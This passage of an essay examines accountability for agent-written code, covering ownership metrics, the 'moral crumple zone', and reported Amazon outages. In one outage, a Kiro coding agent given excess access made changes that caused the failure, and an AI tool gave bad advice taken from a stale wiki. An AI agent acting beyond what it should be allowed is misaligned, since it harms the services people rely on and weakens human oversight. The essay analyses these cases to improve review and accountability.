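Coding agents make these counts hard to interpret. Suppose Nadia makes 40% of the changes to the invoice module, and 15 colleagues each use an agent to make 4%. If the agent works through their accounts, the module has 15 minor contributors and looks badly owned, but if it uses its own account, the only contributors are Nadia and the agent, both major, and the module looks well owned. The code is the same in both cases, and the colleagues may have learned equally little about which clinic can see which invoice.

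An agent that writes a large share of the commits also doesn't gain an owner's experience from them. It may start a new session with only the files and instructions that someone supplies, so it can lack an unwritten rule that came up last month. The older research is still a good reason to have someone who knows each component well, but a company would now have to find that person by asking questions about the component, because the commit count might lead to an account with no person behind it.

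### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The phrase refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Camargo describes the risk as blaming a nearby human who had limited control.

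One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practiced. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them little opportunity to stay in practice.

Reviewing agent-written code is similar in some ways. The agent does the routine work, the reviewer gradually becomes less familiar with the code, and the company relies on the reviewer to notice the rare dangerous change. A rule that makes approvers responsible for everything they approve could then protect the agent's reputation and the manager's schedule while the approver takes the blame.

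But not every reviewer who gets blamed is in a crumple zone. Paul read a short change and could have asked which clinics were allowed to download an invoice. If he had plenty of time and didn't think of it, it is fair to ask him why. If he had 39 other pull requests to review that day and no written rule about who could see what, those conditions explain most of the mistake. A fair inquiry has to find out what the person could have changed, which the name on the approval doesn't show.

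### Amazon's outages

Amazon has twice had to explain outages that journalists linked to its AI tools. Neither case is known to have involved a security flaw, but Amazon faced the same question of whether to blame a person, a tool or its own process.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* repeated a February 2026 *Financial Times* report that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage the previous December after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. Amazon said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work.

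Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake but pointed out that no person had. Both points are reasonable. Access controls exist to limit what any user or program can do, so if an engineer gave the agent too much access, that was an important human decision. But the agent's action is also part of the explanation, since the excess access might have done no harm if the agent had acted differently. The term "user error" also leaves unclear whether the engineer who ran the agent had also set up its access.

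The engineers may also have had limited freedom to avoid the tool. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that blames the user.

However, Amazon named no engineer and mentioned no discipline in its statement. It said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The wording fits the idea of a moral crumple zone better than the remedy does, because Amazon would have had less reason to change the rules for everyone if it had believed that one careless user was the whole problem.

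The other case came in March, after four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said publicly that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

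The deletion may have been an attempt to protect the tools or a correction to a draft that blamed AI for too much; the public accounts don't show which. Either way, the engineer in the wiki incident had some control, since people can check advice before acting on it, but so did whoever was supposed to keep the wiki current. Amazon partly acknowledged this when it said its own systems had let the error "have broader impact than it should have". That is a better explanation than "user error" alone because it identifies something the company can fix.

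The reports also differ on what Amazon changed. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, told staff that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV, relying on a Business Insider report, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, which required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. That could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the requirements applied whether or not engineers had used AI.

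A rule for all changes to critical systems seems better than one aimed at AI-written changes, because it doesn't depend on anyone admitting that they used an agent, and an outage is just as harmful when a person causes it. The senior sign-off rule, if a company did adopt it, could easily create the problem that critics of nominal accountability describe. Suppose one senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each submit five agent-written changes of 200 lines a day. At 400 lines an hour, reading a day's changes would take 20 hours. The senior engineer would have to approve most of them unread, and would then be the obvious person to blame.

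### Four things a company can measure

A company doesn't have to wait for an outage to find out whether its accountable people can still do the job. The billing company could track the following:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a named owner | The share of open vulnerabilities that a current employee has accepted | Software can fill in a default name |
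| Time until a person responds | From the first report until someone with the duty to fix accepts it | An automatic reply or an agent's comment may stop the clock |
| Owners able to explain the code unaided | The share who can answer questions about a randomly chosen function without an agent | The questions may be too easy, or about details that don't matter |
| Repairs reopened | The share of security repairs that someone has to redo within 90 days | Better testing finds more bad repairs |

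In the invoice case, Omar accepted the repair 100 minutes after the bookkeeper called. The company should record the slowest responses as well as the median, because the median could be two hours while one report in ten waits three weeks. It also has to include reports that nobody has accepted yet, because otherwise response times would look better as the backlog grew.

The explanation test is the most direct check on whether accountability exists in name only. In a session that could take 20 minutes, the owner, who may read the code but not consult an agent, explains who may use the function, what data it can reach and what stops everyone else. Someone who knows the product grades the answers. Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest that developers may come to need less detailed knowledge of code as agents take over debugging and maintenance. Developers could still answer these questions without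 remembering variable names.

Results from small samples vary a lot by chance. If the company tests 20 owners a quarter and the number who pass falls from 16 to 12, chance could easily explain the drop. If it tests 100 a quarter and the number falls from 80 to 60, chance is unlikely to explain it. A small company would get a more reliable comparison by using whole years.

Setting targets can also make the measures unreliable. In the course that Pinto and colleagues studied, each pair of students had to deliver 100,000 lines of code. Only three pairs did, all by adding generated filler that their applications never used. In the most extreme case, only 742 of 137,733 lines belonged to the actual application. One of the three pairs also rewrote its project history so that specifications appeared to predate the code. If the billing company paid bonuses for naming owners, every flaw would soon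 have a named owner, but some of those people might not have heard about the flaw. The explanation test should be unannounced and shouldn't affect anyone's pay.

The company could also check whether its inquiries create moral crumple zones by counting how many end only with advice to be careful. If ten inquiries in a row find that a reviewer missed something, but none leads to a new test, a smaller workload or a shared permission check, reviewers are taking the blame for a process that nobody is fixing.

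### What decline would look like

Suppose the billing company's figures changed like this over a year in which agents wrote a growing share of its code:

| Measure | Start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a named owner | 96% | 98% |
| Median time until a person responds | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| Owners able to explain the code unaided | 80% | 50% |
| Repairs reopened | 6% | 14% |

This pattern would be the clearest sign of decline. Nearly every flaw has an owner, so a manager who looked only at the top row would think accountability had improved. But the owners respond more slowly, fewer of them understand what they own, and more of their repairs fail. The change across all four rows matters more than any one number. For example, if the company makes 50 security repairs a year, the last row means that seven were reopened instead of three, which could be chance.

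If all four figures held steady while agents wrote more of the code, that would support the role view, at least for that company. If owners could explain less but responses stayed fast and repairs kept working, the company's tests, records and specialists might be making up for what individuals no longer know. That would support moving more of the responsibility to the organization, although flaws that its tests don't cover would still be a concern. A drop in the share of flaws with a named owner would suggest a simpler problem, such as a reorganization that left folders without a team.

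A team may also respond more slowly because it suddenly receives far more reports, as curl's did in 2026, and not because it cares less. The company should therefore compare its response times with the number of reports per person. If reports doubled but staffing didn't, the company needs more people or fewer features, and it would be unfair to tell the owners to take more responsibility.

When agents write nearly everything, little human-written code remains for comparison, so it is also hard to tell whether agents caused a decline. The company could instead compare changes that a person directed closely with changes that started from an automatic trigger. The automatic ones may be simpler, so the comparison should stay within one risk tier and one kind of task. If owners explain the closely directed changes well and the automatic ones badly, the company could require a person to plan any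 change that touches clinic records, then test the owners again.
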